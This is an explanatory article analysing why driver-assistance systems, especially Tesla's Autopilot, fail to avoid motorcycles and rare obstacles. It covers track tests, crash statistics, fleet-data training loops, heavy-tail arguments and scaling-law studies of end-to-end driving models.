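Of these deaths, only the two in Draper and Boca Raton clearly involved a rider struck from behind in the dark with Autopilot on. NHTSA sent teams to the first two crashes of 2022 and gathered information on the third, but its published findings from the main Autopilot investigation do not separate motorcycles from other obstacles. The findings cover whether drivers were paying attention, not why the software failed to respond.

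### Whether software mistook tail lamps for a distant car

The best-known explanation comes from the motorcycle video channel FortNine, and RideApart's *Here's Why Tesla's Autopilot Might Have A Problem Seeing Motorcycles* presents it as a theory. At night a camera may record little more than a vehicle's tail lamps, and a narrow pair nearby can look like a wide pair far away. The motorcycles in Riverside and Draper were cruisers with low tail lamps set close together.

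In a single image, the spacing between two lamps is not enough to distinguish a motorcycle 20 m ahead from a car 100 m ahead. The angle between the lamps, in radians, is roughly the distance between them divided by their distance from the camera. A motorcycle's lamps 0.3 m apart at 20 m and a car's lamps 1.5 m apart at 100 m therefore both span 0.015 radians, or 0.86 degrees.

Other measurements can distinguish a motorcycle from a car. The table assumes a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels mounted 1.4 m above a flat road, with motorcycle lamps 0.6 m above the road and car lamps at 0.9 m. In both cases the gap closes at 10 mph.

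| Measurement in the image | Motorcycle at 20 m | Car at 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing of the lamps | 30 pixels | 30 pixels |
| Spacing one second later | 39 pixels | 31 pixels |
| Position of the lamps below the horizon | 80 pixels | 10 pixels |

The lamps' position is a strong clue. The car's pitch would have to be about two degrees off the expected angle to hide a 70-pixel difference. Low lamps make the clue stronger because they appear farther below the horizon, so their low height counts against the theory. At 20 m, the car's headlamps would also light the rider and the number plate.

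A consistent error in distance would not stop the car from braking either. Software that overestimated the distance to the motorcycle fivefold would also overestimate the closing speed fivefold, at 50 mph instead of 10. The calculated time to collision would still be 4.5 seconds because the two errors cancel. Closing at 50 mph requires earlier braking than closing at 10, so the software should slow the car sooner.

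The theory therefore explains the crashes only if a second failure also occurs. The software might estimate speed separately from distance, for example by assuming that a distant car is keeping pace with traffic, or the tracker might reject the calculated speed as implausible and drop the object. Both are possible, but neither follows from the spacing of the lamps.

The crash evidence for the theory is weaker than it was in 2022. The theory cannot explain the Riverside crash if the motorcycle was lying on the road. The car in the Draper crash was a 2020 model, built before Tesla switched to cameras alone, so it may still have had a working radar that measured distance directly. A track test could settle whether the lamps matter, but the theory is conjecture until someone publishes one. Engineers could drive the same car at night toward the same motorcycle dummy with one lamp, a narrow pair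 and a wide pair, and compare when the car brakes.

### Size, radar return and training data

A motorcycle and rider are about 0.8 m wide, compared with 1.8 m for a car. At 100 m, the same camera records the motorcycle as 16 pixels wide and the car as 36. IIHS researcher David Kidd says motorcycles' small size makes them harder for both cameras and radar to identify, especially at higher speeds.

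IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023) reports tests in which Kidd and researchers from Transport Canada drove five cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years toward various targets at 31, 37 and 44 mph. The cars failed to warn the driver in about 1 out of 10 trials with the standard car dummy and about 3 out of 10 with two motorcycle dummies. All five cars had earned the top rating in IIHS's older test, which used only a car dummy.

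The systems responded less reliably to motorcycles in these trials, but the trials don't show that size was the reason, because a motorcycle also differs from a car in shape and radar return. The same cars warned in fewer than 8 out of 10 trials with a school bus, a fire truck and a tractor-trailer, which are all larger than a car, so small size cannot be the whole explanation. Kidd suggests that the large vehicles' dimensions confuse the algorithms. Another possibility is that suppliers tuned their systems to the car dummies used in safety ratings.

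**Radar return.** A motorcycle has less metal facing the radar, so its echo is weaker. This costs less range than one might expect, because the strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance. If a motorcycle reflects a tenth as much energy as a car, the radar detects it at 56 percent of the distance:

(1/10)^(1/4) = 0.56

A radar that picks up a car at 150 m would then detect the motorcycle at 84 m. The shorter range could delay ACC's gentle braking behind a very slow motorcycle, but at a closing speed of 10 mph the car would still need 19 seconds to reach it. A weak echo can also disappear among stronger ones from a truck or a guardrail, and that possibility is harder to rule out. Dutch track tests from 2017 give little support to the idea that weak echoes are the main problem. Motorcycle Minds (2018) reports that some of the cars detected motorcycles from farther away than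 they detected a passenger car.

**Training data.** Motorcycles are rare in traffic and rarer still at night, so a camera network has fewer examples to learn from. Networks generally perform worse on what they have seldom seen, so this could plausibly explain the 2022 crashes. But manufacturers do not publish how many night-time motorcycles their training data contain, and nobody has published a production system's results before and after more were added. Like the tail-lamp explanation, this one remains unconfirmed.

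### Riders near the edge of the lane

Lane position is the only proposed cause that researchers have varied directly on a track. After the Norwegian crash, European motorcycle groups raised concerns with the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. Westerband (2018) tested the ACC of six cars for the agency, including a Tesla Model S, a Volvo V40 and a Volkswagen Golf, in *Adaptive Cruise Control & Motorcycle Recognition*. All six detected motorcycles worse than cars when the rider was more than 1.2 m from the centre of the lane. Motorcycle Minds reports that in those cases the driver had to act to prevent a collision.

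Software can more easily place a motorcycle in the wrong lane than a car. In a lane 3.5 m wide, each line is 1.75 m from the centre. If a rider is 1.2 m from the centre and the software places the motorcycle 60 cm too close to the line, it appears to be in the next lane. A car has to stay near the middle of the lane to fit, so the same error rarely puts it in the next one.

Volvo's manual for the XC60, as quoted by Motorcycle Minds, warns that vehicles away from the centre of the lane may go undetected. This matters for motorcyclists because they usually ride in the left or right wheel track, where there is less oil and debris, according to RevZilla. But wheel tracks are only about 0.8 m from the centre, so the Dutch result does not prove that ACC loses riders in their usual position. Westerband ran each test only a few times and calls the study indicative, with "little to no statistical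 significance".

A later American study gives some support. Forkenbrock, Zeits and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Light-Vehicle Automatic Emergency Brake System Responses*, tested four cars for NHTSA with motorcycle dummies placed either directly ahead or a quarter of the car's width to the left. The two cars tested at 80 km/h (50 mph) hit a stopped dummy in 5 of 14 runs when it was directly ahead and in 9 of 12 when it was to the left. The numbers are small, and the cars were using AEB, not ACC. But the dummy was well within the car's path in both positions, so ideally its position should not have mattered.

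### How much AEB reduces crashes with motorcycles

Cicchino and Kidd (2024), in *Are front crash prevention systems less effective at preventing rear-end crashes*, compared passenger vehicles with and without FCW and AEB, using more than 160,000 rear-end crashes in 18 states from 2017 to 2021. The striking vehicles were from model years 2016 to 2020. Cicchino and Kidd counted crashes per registered vehicle per year and adjusted for make, model, state and year.

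| Vehicle struck | Reduction in rear-end crashes with FCW and AEB | Crashes remaining per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger vehicle | 53% | 47 |
| Motorcycle | 41% | 59 |
| Medium or heavy truck | 38% | 62 |

The reductions for motorcycles and trucks were both significantly smaller than for passenger vehicles, though AEB still prevented about four in ten crashes into motorcycles. If every passenger vehicle had AEB, and it worked as well for motorcycles and trucks as it does for passenger vehicles, it would prevent about 500 more motorcycle crashes and 5,500 more truck crashes a year in the United States.

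The study measures FCW and AEB, not Level 2 driver assistance, so it cannot show whether a car is more or less likely to hit a motorcycle when Autopilot is on. It also combines day and night, and the systems it covers are now several years old.

Driver assistance is particularly weak at detecting stopped motorcycles. RevZilla describes an earlier trial in which cars passed 95 percent of warning tests with a stopped car ahead, but only 32 percent with a stopped motorcycle.

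### The IIHS test with a motorcycle and a trailer

In 2024 IIHS introduced a test that reflects these weaknesses. A car approaches a stationary car dummy, motorcycle dummy or real semitrailer from behind at 31, 37 and 43 mph. The dummies stand in the centre of the lane in some runs and to one side in others.

IIHS scores both the warning and the braking in tests with the dummies. With the trailer, it scores only the warning and the test driver steers away, so a good rating is not evidence that a car will brake for a trailer. Braking counts for two-thirds of the points. Warnings earn points if they come at least 2.1 seconds before the collision. At 43 mph, hard braking has to begin at least 1.2 seconds before the collision to prevent it, so a driver who reacts within 0.9 seconds of the warning can still stop.

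Of the first ten small SUVs rated, only the Subaru Forester earned a good rating, and two others were acceptable. IIHS (2024) reports that the Forester stopped before hitting the motorcycle at the two lower speeds. In the 43 mph runs it hit the dummy, but after slowing by about 30 mph on average. The Chevrolet Equinox, which earned a poor rating, hardly slowed for the motorcycle.

Ten months later, 22 of the next 30 vehicles were rated good or acceptable. IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025) says motorcycles were the most common difficulty for the rest. All seven vehicles rated poor hit the motorcycle even at 31 mph when it was in the centre of the lane. Those rated acceptable failed to avoid it at 43 mph, and some were still going more than 25 mph when they hit it. A car earns most of its points in other runs, so it can be rated acceptable despite a serious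 weakness with motorcycles.

By March 2026, more than 70 percent of the 85 models tested from 2025 and more than 77 percent of those tested so far from 2026 were rated good or acceptable, according to IIHS (2026). The mix of models changes from year to year, so the trend partly depends on which cars IIHS tested. But individual models also improved. The Mazda CX-5 went from poor to good with its 2026 redesign, according to IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards*. IIHS now requires an acceptable or good result for its highest award, which gives carmakers a new incentive to improve.

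Avoiding motorcycles at these speeds is therefore possible with production sensors. The test is run in daylight at speeds up to 43 mph, so it does not show how the same cars perform on a dark freeway.

### Federal and European tests

Forkenbrock and colleagues tested AEB in more detail, with two makes of motorcycle dummy, cruise control off and speeds up to 80 km/h. They based the scenarios on the US braking standard, which uses only a car as the lead vehicle. For a stopped motorcycle, the table combines results from both dummies and both lane positions. Runs normally ended once a car had hit the dummy repeatedly or at high speed.

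| Speed | Subaru Crosstrek (cameras) | Toyota Corolla (camera and radar) | Cadillac Lyriq (camera and radar) | Tesla Model 3 (cameras) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h (19 mph) | 0 of 20 hit | 0 of 20 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 10 |
| 40 km/h (25 mph) | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 2 |
| 60 km/h (37 mph) | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 9 | not tested |
| 70 km/h (43 mph) | 12 of 13 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 9 | not tested |
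| 80 km/h (50 mph) | not tested | 10 of 15 | 4 of 11 | not tested |

The Tesla had ample room to stop if its software had reacted in time, because hard braking from 30 km/h takes little more than 4 m. In all the collisions from 30 km/h, the impact speed was 14.4 km/h or less, so the car did brake, but too late or too weakly.

The lack of radar is not a sufficient explanation. The Subaru also relies on cameras and did far better, perhaps because its stereo pair measures distance directly. Tesla's Cybertruck later met the IIHS requirement for the highest award. Forkenbrock and colleagues tested one example of each model, with Tesla software from 2024, and NHTSA cautions against drawing conclusions about particular models from the report.

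A moving motorcycle was much easier for all four cars to avoid. When it was travelling at 20 km/h (12 mph), the Subaru, Toyota and Cadillac avoided it in every run at up to 80 km/h. The Tesla did so at up to 60 km/h, a closing speed of 40 km/h (25 mph). If the closing speeds in Draper and Boca Raton were low, a 2024 Model 3 would probably have avoided such a crash in daylight with AEB alone, which makes the missing night-time results more important.

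In one setup with a braking motorcycle, the results depended on the make of dummy. The Toyota followed 40 m behind at 50 km/h, and the motorcycle braked hard to a stop. With one make, the car avoided a collision every time. With the other, it hit the dummy in 4 of 6 runs at 48 to 49 km/h, having barely slowed. Both dummies are designed to meet the same international standard, and the researchers could not explain the difference. A system this sensitive to small details of the target may also respond differently to different real motorcycles.

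Euro NCAP added motorcyclists to its AEB tests in 2023. In these tests, a car approaches a stationary or braking motorcyclist from behind, or turns across the path of an oncoming one. Forkenbrock and colleagues used one of the dummies approved for that programme. Euro NCAP's separate tests of driver assistance now include a stationary motorcyclist revealed when the car ahead changes lanes.

There is much less evidence from darkness. Forkenbrock and colleagues tested only in daylight. Ricketts's *Assessment of Light Vehicle ADAS in Response to Two Wheeled Vehicles* describes another NHTSA programme with stopped motorcycles by day and night, but its slides give no night-time failure rate. The motorcycle stands 2 m behind a stopped car, as it might in a traffic queue, which exposes a system that brakes for the car and ignores the motorcycle. If the motorcycle is 2.2 m long and the test vehicle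 brakes just hard enough to stop at the car's bumper, it hits the motorcycle at about 18 mph.

Pedestrian tests indirectly indicate how darkness can affect these systems. McFarland reported that 19 of 23 vehicles earned one of the top two IIHS ratings by day, while at night only four earned the highest and more than half earned a basic score or no credit. The effect may be smaller for motorcycles because, unlike pedestrians, they have tail lamps.

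### Comparison with human drivers

Human drivers also often run into motorcycles at night, so a few deaths with driver assistance engaged do not show that the technology makes such crashes more likely. IIHS puts motorcyclist deaths from rear impacts at more than 200 a year in the United States. An IIHS analysis also found that, in rear-end crashes of all severities, motorcycles struck passenger vehicles more often than the reverse.

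Cars with AEB hit 41 percent fewer motorcycles from behind than cars without it. Level 2 driver assistance is harder to judge, because the system may respond to motorcycles that a driver would miss, but drivers may also watch the road less while using it. McFarland cites research in which drivers looked away more often while using Autopilot. A fair test would therefore compare drivers using the system to similar drivers not using it.

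The public data allow only a rough calculation, which falls well short of an answer. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so 200 deaths a year is one for every 16 billion miles. Three motorcyclists are known to have died between 2022 and 2024 after a Tesla with driver assistance on hit them, in Draper, Boca Raton and near Seattle. For three deaths to match the average rate, drivers would have had to cover 48 billion miles with the system on in those three years, or 16 billion a year. With two million Teslas on the road, that is 8,000 miles per car per year, which is probably more than owners drove with the system on.

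But three deaths are too few to support a conclusion. A system with a true average of 0.6 deaths over the period would have about a 2.5 percent chance of producing three or more. With that average, Autopilot would match the average driver if it covered 3.3 billion miles a year. The average driver's rate also covers all roads and hours, while people use Autopilot mostly on highways. People began counting because of a cluster of crashes in one summer, which makes the rate look higher than it would in a period chosen in advance.

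A better study would count all rear-end crashes with motorcycles, not just fatal ones, for the same car models on the same types of road at the same hours. It would need the miles driven with the system on and off, which federal crash reports do not contain. It would also have to assign a crash to the system if the driver took over in the last few seconds before impact.

Even without mileage data, researchers could test whether assistance is worse at avoiding motorcycles than cars by comparing how many of each are hit by drivers with and without it. Suppose that, per billion night-time highway miles, drivers without assistance hit 100 cars and 4 motorcycles from behind, and drivers with it hit 40 cars and 3.2 motorcycles. Assistance would have doubled the number of motorcycles hit per 100 cars hit, from 4 to 8, but it would still have reduced the danger to motorcyclists by a fifth. Assistance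 can therefore be less effective for motorcycles than for cars and still make riders safer, and the AEB figures show both effects.

### Press counts that single out Tesla

Futurism reported that the website FuelArc had counted five motorcyclist deaths in federal reports since 2022, all involving Teslas. The front of the Tesla was damaged in four of the five cases. Futurism concluded that Tesla was responsible for every recorded death of this kind.

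The number does not support such a strong claim. Tesla files about 85 percent of all Level 2 crash reports. If every report were equally likely to involve a motorcyclist's death, regardless of company, there would be a 44 percent chance that all five deaths involved Teslas. Front-end damage also does not prove that the car hit a rider. In Riverside, the car hit a motorcycle whose rider had already come off.

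Tesla's large share of reports partly reflects how companies learn of crashes. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company, while other companies' reports may arrive late or not at all, as Fortune (2022) noted. A police report on a motorcyclist's death may not mention driver assistance, as happened in Moraine, so another company might never learn that its system was on. The absence of deaths in other companies' reports is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

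NHTSA found that Tesla largely receives data only from crashes that set off an air bag, a seat-belt tensioner or a similar device, and that air bags deploy in 18 percent of crashes reported to police. Motorcycle crashes are especially easy to miss. A car weighing 1,800 kg that hits a motorcycle and rider weighing 330 kg at a closing speed of 25 mph loses only about 4 mph, which is usually too little to deploy the front air bags. In a 2026 letter, Senator Markey's office raised a similar concern that Tesla's safety statistics for Full Self-Driving may leave out serious crashes if the company receives no data from them. NHTSA has also investigated whether Tesla reported crashes late, according to Fortune (2026).

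NHTSA's special investigations are no better for comparison. The agency chooses which crashes to examine, and it may choose one because it resembles earlier ones. In July 2022, 39 of its 48 open cases on driver assistance involved Teslas, according to Common Tread.

NHTSA found in 2024 that differences in data collection do not fully explain why Tesla's crash reports differ from other companies'. It based its case against Autopilot on how the crashes happened, including how long the hazard had been visible, rather than on a simple count. The same approach would work for motorcycle crashes if Tesla and other manufacturers released the video and detection logs. Those records could show whether the software missed the rider, placed the motorcycle in another lane or misjudged its distance.

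## 2021 to 2026: Whether fleet data closes the gaps

In May 2021, Tesla began delivering cars without forward radar in North America. A neural network now had to estimate distance and closing speed from video. The usual reason for ignoring stationary objects was gone with the radar, but the network had to learn from examples to recognize a stopped truck and judge how fast the car was approaching it. If it missed one, Tesla could search its fleet data (the recordings and statistics that customers' cars send back) for similar scenes and retrain it.

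### The case for learning from customers' cars

Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, defended the change at a computer vision conference that June. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) reports that he rated the new vision system a hundred times better than the radar, which was "starting to contribute noise". Software can in principle keep a second sensor from doing harm by giving its poor measurements very little weight, but it must also work out which radar echo belongs to which object in the image. If it matches a bridge's echo to a car driving underneath, the combined estimate is worse than the camera's alone, and the Tesla may brake unnecessarily.

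Karpathy also said that with a large, clean and diverse dataset and a large network, "success is guaranteed". According to IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, cameras are cheap enough for Tesla to fit to every car, so each car sold can collect data, while competitors rely on a small number of lidar-equipped cars driven by employees.

As a hypothetical example of how large that advantage could be, suppose 500,000 customers each drive 30 miles a day, and a rival runs 500 test cars for 200 miles a day each. The customers would cover 15 million miles a day, so they would meet a once-in-100-million-miles event about once a week. The test cars would cover 100,000 miles a day and meet one about every 2.7 years.

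Tesla also immediately lost a safety recognition from NHTSA because of the change, according to The Next Web's *We have Tesla's new supercomputer to blame for its Autopilot tech switch* (2021).

### How the data loop works

When a customer's car passes an overturned truck, the scene can improve the software in other cars only if Tesla collects, labels and trains on it, then tests the result.

Cars can't upload everything they record, so the loop starts with a trigger, a rule in the car's software for when to save a clip. Tesla's 2021 training set had one million 10-second clips and took up 1.5 petabytes, or about 1.5 GB per clip. At that rate, an hour of driving would take up 540 GB. The newsletter Dynamically Typed reported that Tesla had 221 triggers, all written by hand. Some fired when two cameras, or a camera and the radar, gave conflicting readings. Others fired in scenes that engineers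 expected to be difficult, such as tunnel entrances and cars carrying objects on the roof.

After the upload, Tesla labels the clip in a data centre, using networks too large and slow to run in a car. These networks can also use close views of the truck to label it in earlier frames, when it was farther away. In 2021, Tesla used radar data to check these labels, and people corrected the results. The training set contained six billion labelled objects with their distances and speeds.

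Engineers then retrain the network with the new clips. NVIDIA, which supplied the chips for Tesla's training computer, describes running a network through the recorded scenes until it makes no mistakes. A network can memorise the scenes it trained on, so this is a weak test by itself, and Tesla therefore also installs the new network in customers' cars in "shadow mode", where it makes predictions without controlling the car. The company compared those predictions with the older network's output, the radar and the driver's behaviour, and used the disagreements to find more clips. Tesla completed seven rounds of this process before releasing the system that replaced radar.

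This approach can do more than Tesla's 2016 plan to list the locations of harmless bridges, because a network that has learned to recognise bridges can recognise them on any road.

### End-to-end networks and the 10-billion-mile target

The networks of 2021 detected objects, and hand-written code planned how to drive around them. In an end-to-end system, one network turns video directly into a driving path. Tesla switched to this design for city driving in early 2024 and for highways in late September 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

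Tesla's *Article 39*, a document supporting its application for European approval, describes a network that learns to imitate good human driving. The driver's steering and braking can therefore serve as the label. If a thousand drivers brake for overturned trucks, the network gets a thousand examples even though nobody has identified the trucks.

But a recording does not show why a driver braked. The driver could have been reacting to the truck, a flashing sign or the brake lights of other cars. A network that learned to respond to the brake lights would do well until its car was the first to reach the scene.

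Ashok Elluswamy, Karpathy's successor, said in October 2025 that every day the fleet generated the equivalent of 500 years of driving, Teslarati reported. At an average of 30 mph, that is about 130 million miles. Tesla's software selects the most valuable samples for training and discards the rest.

In January 2026, Elon Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving would take roughly 10 billion miles of training data because reality has a "super long tail of complexity", according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Elon Musk*. Electrek noted that he had earlier suggested 6 billion would be enough. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) reported that customers had driven nearly 6 billion miles with Full Self-Driving by the end of September 2025.

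The total passed 10 billion miles in May 2026 and was growing by about 29 million miles a day, according to Carscoops. Customers still had to supervise the system. Passing the target is weak evidence for or against fleet data closing the gaps, because the total counts miles driven with the system on, and Tesla trains on only a small selection of what its cars record.

### How often a fleet meets rare events

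Suppose an event happens on average *p* times per mile, independently of what happened before. The chance that a fleet never meets it in *N* miles is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

If a car meets an overturned truck once in 100 million miles, a fleet has a 37 percent chance of never having met one after 100 million miles and a 0.005 percent chance after a billion. After 10 billion miles, it would have met one 100 times on average.

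One recording is rarely enough to train a network, however. The table assumes that it needs 1,000.

| The event happens once in | Expected encounters in 10 billion miles | Chance of no encounter | Miles for 1,000 recordings | Miles if triggers save one encounter in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 10,000 | almost zero | 1 billion | 10 billion |
| 100 million miles | 100 | almost zero | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
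| 1 billion miles | 10 | 0.005% | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 10 billion miles | 1 | 37% | 10 trillion | 100 trillion |

At 29 million miles a day, it takes more than nine years to accumulate 100 billion miles and 94 years to accumulate a trillion. If Tesla can also use clips from manual driving, the total rises to 130 million miles a day, and the times fall to about two and 21 years. The network may need far fewer than 1,000 examples if its training on upright trucks carries over.

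A fleet may still meet many surprises even after it has recorded every kind that is moderately rare. If *p_i* is the rate of each kind of event, the rate at which the fleet meets kinds it has never met before is

u(N) = Σ p_i · e^(−p_i N)

This rate depends heavily on how many kinds of surprise there are. The next table compares two invented worlds in which a car meets a surprise once every 100,000 miles. One world has 1,000 kinds of surprise, and the other has 10 million, each far rarer.

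| Miles driven by the fleet | New kind of event, if 1,000 kinds each occur once in 100 million miles | New kind of event, if 10 million kinds each occur once in a trillion miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | every 100,000 miles | every 100,000 miles |
| 100 million | every 272,000 miles | every 100,000 miles |
| 1 billion | every 2.2 billion miles | every 100,000 miles |
| 10 billion | practically never | every 101,000 miles |

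A billion miles of data removes nearly all the novelty in the world with fewer kinds of event, while 10 billion miles removes one percent of it in the other. Real roads lie between these extremes, with some kinds of event common and others extremely rare.

A company can estimate its position without knowing how many kinds exist, using a method that the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. The expected number of kinds that a fleet meets exactly once in *N* miles is Σ p_i N · e^(−p_i N), which is *N* times the rate of new kinds. Dividing the number of kinds met exactly once, *n₁*, by the miles driven therefore gives an estimate of that rate:

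u(N) ≈ n₁ / N

In the world with 10 million kinds, the fleet would have met about 99,000 of them exactly once after 10 billion miles. Dividing the 10 billion miles by 99,000 gives one new kind per 101,000 miles, as in the table.

The estimate measures novelty rather than failure, since a network may handle a new kind of truck that resembles others. The result also depends on how finely engineers divide events into kinds, so it is most useful for tracking one company's data over time.

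### Obstacles that trigger no upload

The calculation that allows for missed uploads assumes that triggers save a fixed share of encounters, but the share is probably lowest for the worst failures. Suppose 1,000 cars pass overturned trucks. In 900 cases, the network detects the truck late or intermittently, and this uncertainty triggers an upload half the time. In the other 100, the network never detects the truck, and the triggers save only one clip. Tesla then has 450 recordings of late or intermittent detection and one of a complete miss, so complete misses make up 10 percent of the encounters but only about 0.2 percent of the recordings.

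In cars with radar, an echo from an object that the camera network had not reported could trigger an upload. Cars built without radar cannot make that comparison, but differences between cameras still help identify misses, as do objects that the network first detects at close range.

Broader triggers would catch more misses but also collect a lot of ordinary driving. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.39 million miles of driving logs from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. They used automatic rules to find rare situations such as debris, construction detours and emergency vehicles blocking the road. Only 6,888 miles matched, and human reviewers rejected about 70 percent of those, leaving about one in every 3,000 miles searched.

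At the 2021 conference, someone asked Karpathy whether Tesla could generate its triggers automatically. He thought this would be very difficult, because a person has to sense that something like a tunnel entrance will be a challenge. The loop is therefore best at collecting examples of problems that engineers have already thought of.

The best answer to this objection is that human drivers' reactions can show what the network missed. Nearly all drivers brake for an overturned truck or steer around it. If the network in shadow mode plans to continue at full speed, its disagreement with the driver reveals the miss even though the network detected nothing. This comparison also works during manual driving, so it covers many more miles than driver assistance does.

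Some misses still go undetected. A driver who changes lanes early may leave no obvious disagreement with the system. Drivers also take over for reasons unrelated to safety, which adds irrelevant clips. When the driver is not watching, as in many of the fatal crashes, nobody intervenes, and the crash itself reveals the miss. But serious crashes provide few examples, and Tesla may receive no data from collisions with motorcycles.

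### The heavy-tail argument

Phil Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer, argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never make autonomous vehicles acceptably safe. A distribution has a heavy tail if very rare events together make up a large share of the total, as in the world with 10 million kinds. Fixing each event after it occurs then barely changes the rate of new surprises. Koopman concluded that vehicles must also recognise unfamiliar situations and remain safe in them.

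Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, adds that an event can be rare in the training data but not on the road. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

Combinations of ordinary things can also change what a car should do. A car should stop and then continue if a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, but if a construction worker is holding the sign, it should wait until the worker turns it. A hundred ordinary features can form 161,700 groups of three and 3.9 million groups of four, so it is quite plausible that the tail contains millions of kinds of situations.

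Advocates can reply that a network does not need to see every combination. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that models trained on more data became better at combining familiar elements in new scenes. The heavy-tail argument is strongest for objects and combinations unlike anything in the training data, and weaker for variations on familiar ones.

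Retraining can also undo earlier gains. A network uses the same weights for every situation, so training it on overturned trucks can change how it responds to trailers or shadows. Engineers limit this by mixing old clips with new ones and repeating old tests, but those tests only cover problems they have already found. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that each software update may invalidate the experience gained with earlier versions.

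It is hard to verify that a system reliably detects rare obstacles. If a system handles *n* encounters without a miss, its true miss rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. To show that one version misses fewer than 1 in 100 overturned trucks, Tesla would need about 300 encounters without a miss. If cars met one overturned truck every 100 million miles, that would take 30 billion miles, or nearly three years at 29 million miles a day. Engineers can test much faster by replaying old recordings, but the results are valid only if they kept those clips out of the training data.

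Koopman considers the industry's use of remote human assistants an admission that training alone will not cover the long tail of rare situations. In a car with Level 2 driver assistance, the driver has that role. A remote assistant can help only if the vehicle requests help, and it will not do so when its network has high confidence in a wrong output. A driver faces the same problem when the car indicates that the road is clear.

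### What happens when developers add more data

Several companies have measured how driving models improve with more data. Their studies usually fit a power law, in which each doubling of the data cuts the error by a fixed percentage. Open-loop tests measure how far the model's predicted path for a recorded scene is from the path the human driver took. In closed-loop tests, the model drives in a simulator, so its mistakes affect what happens next.

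Zheng and colleagues, some of whom worked at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, trained models on up to four million recordings, about 30,000 hours of driving. The open-loop error was proportional to

X^(−0.188)

where *X* is the number of recordings. Each doubling therefore cut the error by about 12 percent. In the simulator, safety improved quickly at first, but the gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 recordings.

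*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used up to 8,192 hours of NVIDIA's data and estimates that reducing the error in the predicted endpoint by another 1 percent would take about 4,000 more hours, and reducing it by 5 percent would take 273,000. The fitted curve levels off about 7 percent below the error already reached, so no amount of data would improve that model much beyond that. The limit depended partly on the network's size, since a larger network matched the smaller one's best result with 63 percent less data.

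*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) draws on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human drivers. When the researchers enlarged the dataset and the model together, failures in simulation kept falling, following a power law.

| Study | Largest dataset | Open-loop result | Closed-loop result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 30,000 hours | Error falls about 12% per doubling | Safety gains slow down |
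| Naumann and colleagues | 8,192 hours | The next 5% needs 273,000 more hours | No improvement after 256 hours |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | 447,000 hours | Error falls, perhaps toward a floor | Failures keep falling |

The NVIDIA and Waymo results differ partly because the two teams ran different tests. Naumann and colleagues used camera images, and the simulator's images may have differed too much from real ones. They also tested mainly lane-keeping, on two highways with little traffic. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) also found improvement in closed-loop tests, but its imitation-trained model approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes.

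The Waymo study is the best evidence that more data and computing power can improve driving. However, its models received lists of road users that a perception system had detected. If that system missed an overturned truck, the truck would not be on the list, so the study provides little evidence about whether more data prevents such misses. None of these studies measured the miss rate for rare obstacles, and average error can fall a lot while that rate stays the same.

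Choosing the right data appears to matter more than collecting more of everything. Zheng and colleagues kept the total amount of data constant but raised the share of two rare manoeuvres that their model handled badly. Doubling the share reduced the model's error in those situations by 9.7 to 16.9 percent, and quadrupling it reduced the error by 22.8 to 32.9 percent. This took only a few hundred to a few thousand recordings. But for an event that happens once in 100 million miles, going from 100 recordings to 200 takes another 10 billion miles of driving.

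### Tests with unfamiliar obstacles

Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test rare situations more directly. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) inserted pedestrians and stationary cars into real recordings, in the path the recording car had taken, and compared the paths that six driving models planned with and without the object. The inserted objects were easy to recognise, and a standard detector found them in 99.3 percent of the front-camera images.

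When the inserted car was two seconds ahead, four of the models produced safe plans only 1.9 to 5.6 percentage points more often than they did without seeing it. For two NVIDIA models, called Alpamayo, the increase was 22 to 29 points. The results were nearly the same without the cases in which even hard braking could not have prevented a collision.

The Alpamayo models also describe a scene in words before planning a path. In recordings similar to their training data, one model described the inserted car as stationary in only a third of cases, and the other in only a quarter. Theodoridis and colleagues suspect that training had biased the models to predict that vehicles ahead are moving. A network can learn a bias similar to the old stationary-object filter because nearly every vehicle ahead of a moving car is also moving.

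The Alpamayo models also often mentioned an inserted pedestrian and still planned to drive on. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), which introduces a set of rare scenes from south-western Germany, describes the same problem.

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, found a similar gap between detecting and acting. They tested seven models in a simulator on pairs of routes that were identical except for one unfamiliar element, which lowered the average success rate by 22.8 percent. On one route, trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road. A model with lidar correctly detected a vehicle there but planned to continue at full speed. Better sensors would not have helped another model, which received the exact position of every object from the simulator, and its combined score still fell by 69.5 percent.

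These results weaken the idea that large amounts of ordinary driving teach a network to stop for anything in its path. But they also include the best evidence for targeted training. Theodoridis and colleagues briefly trained one model further on edited scenes, and it learned to brake hard. It also braked for objects absent from that training and in unedited scenes, and its normal driving changed little.

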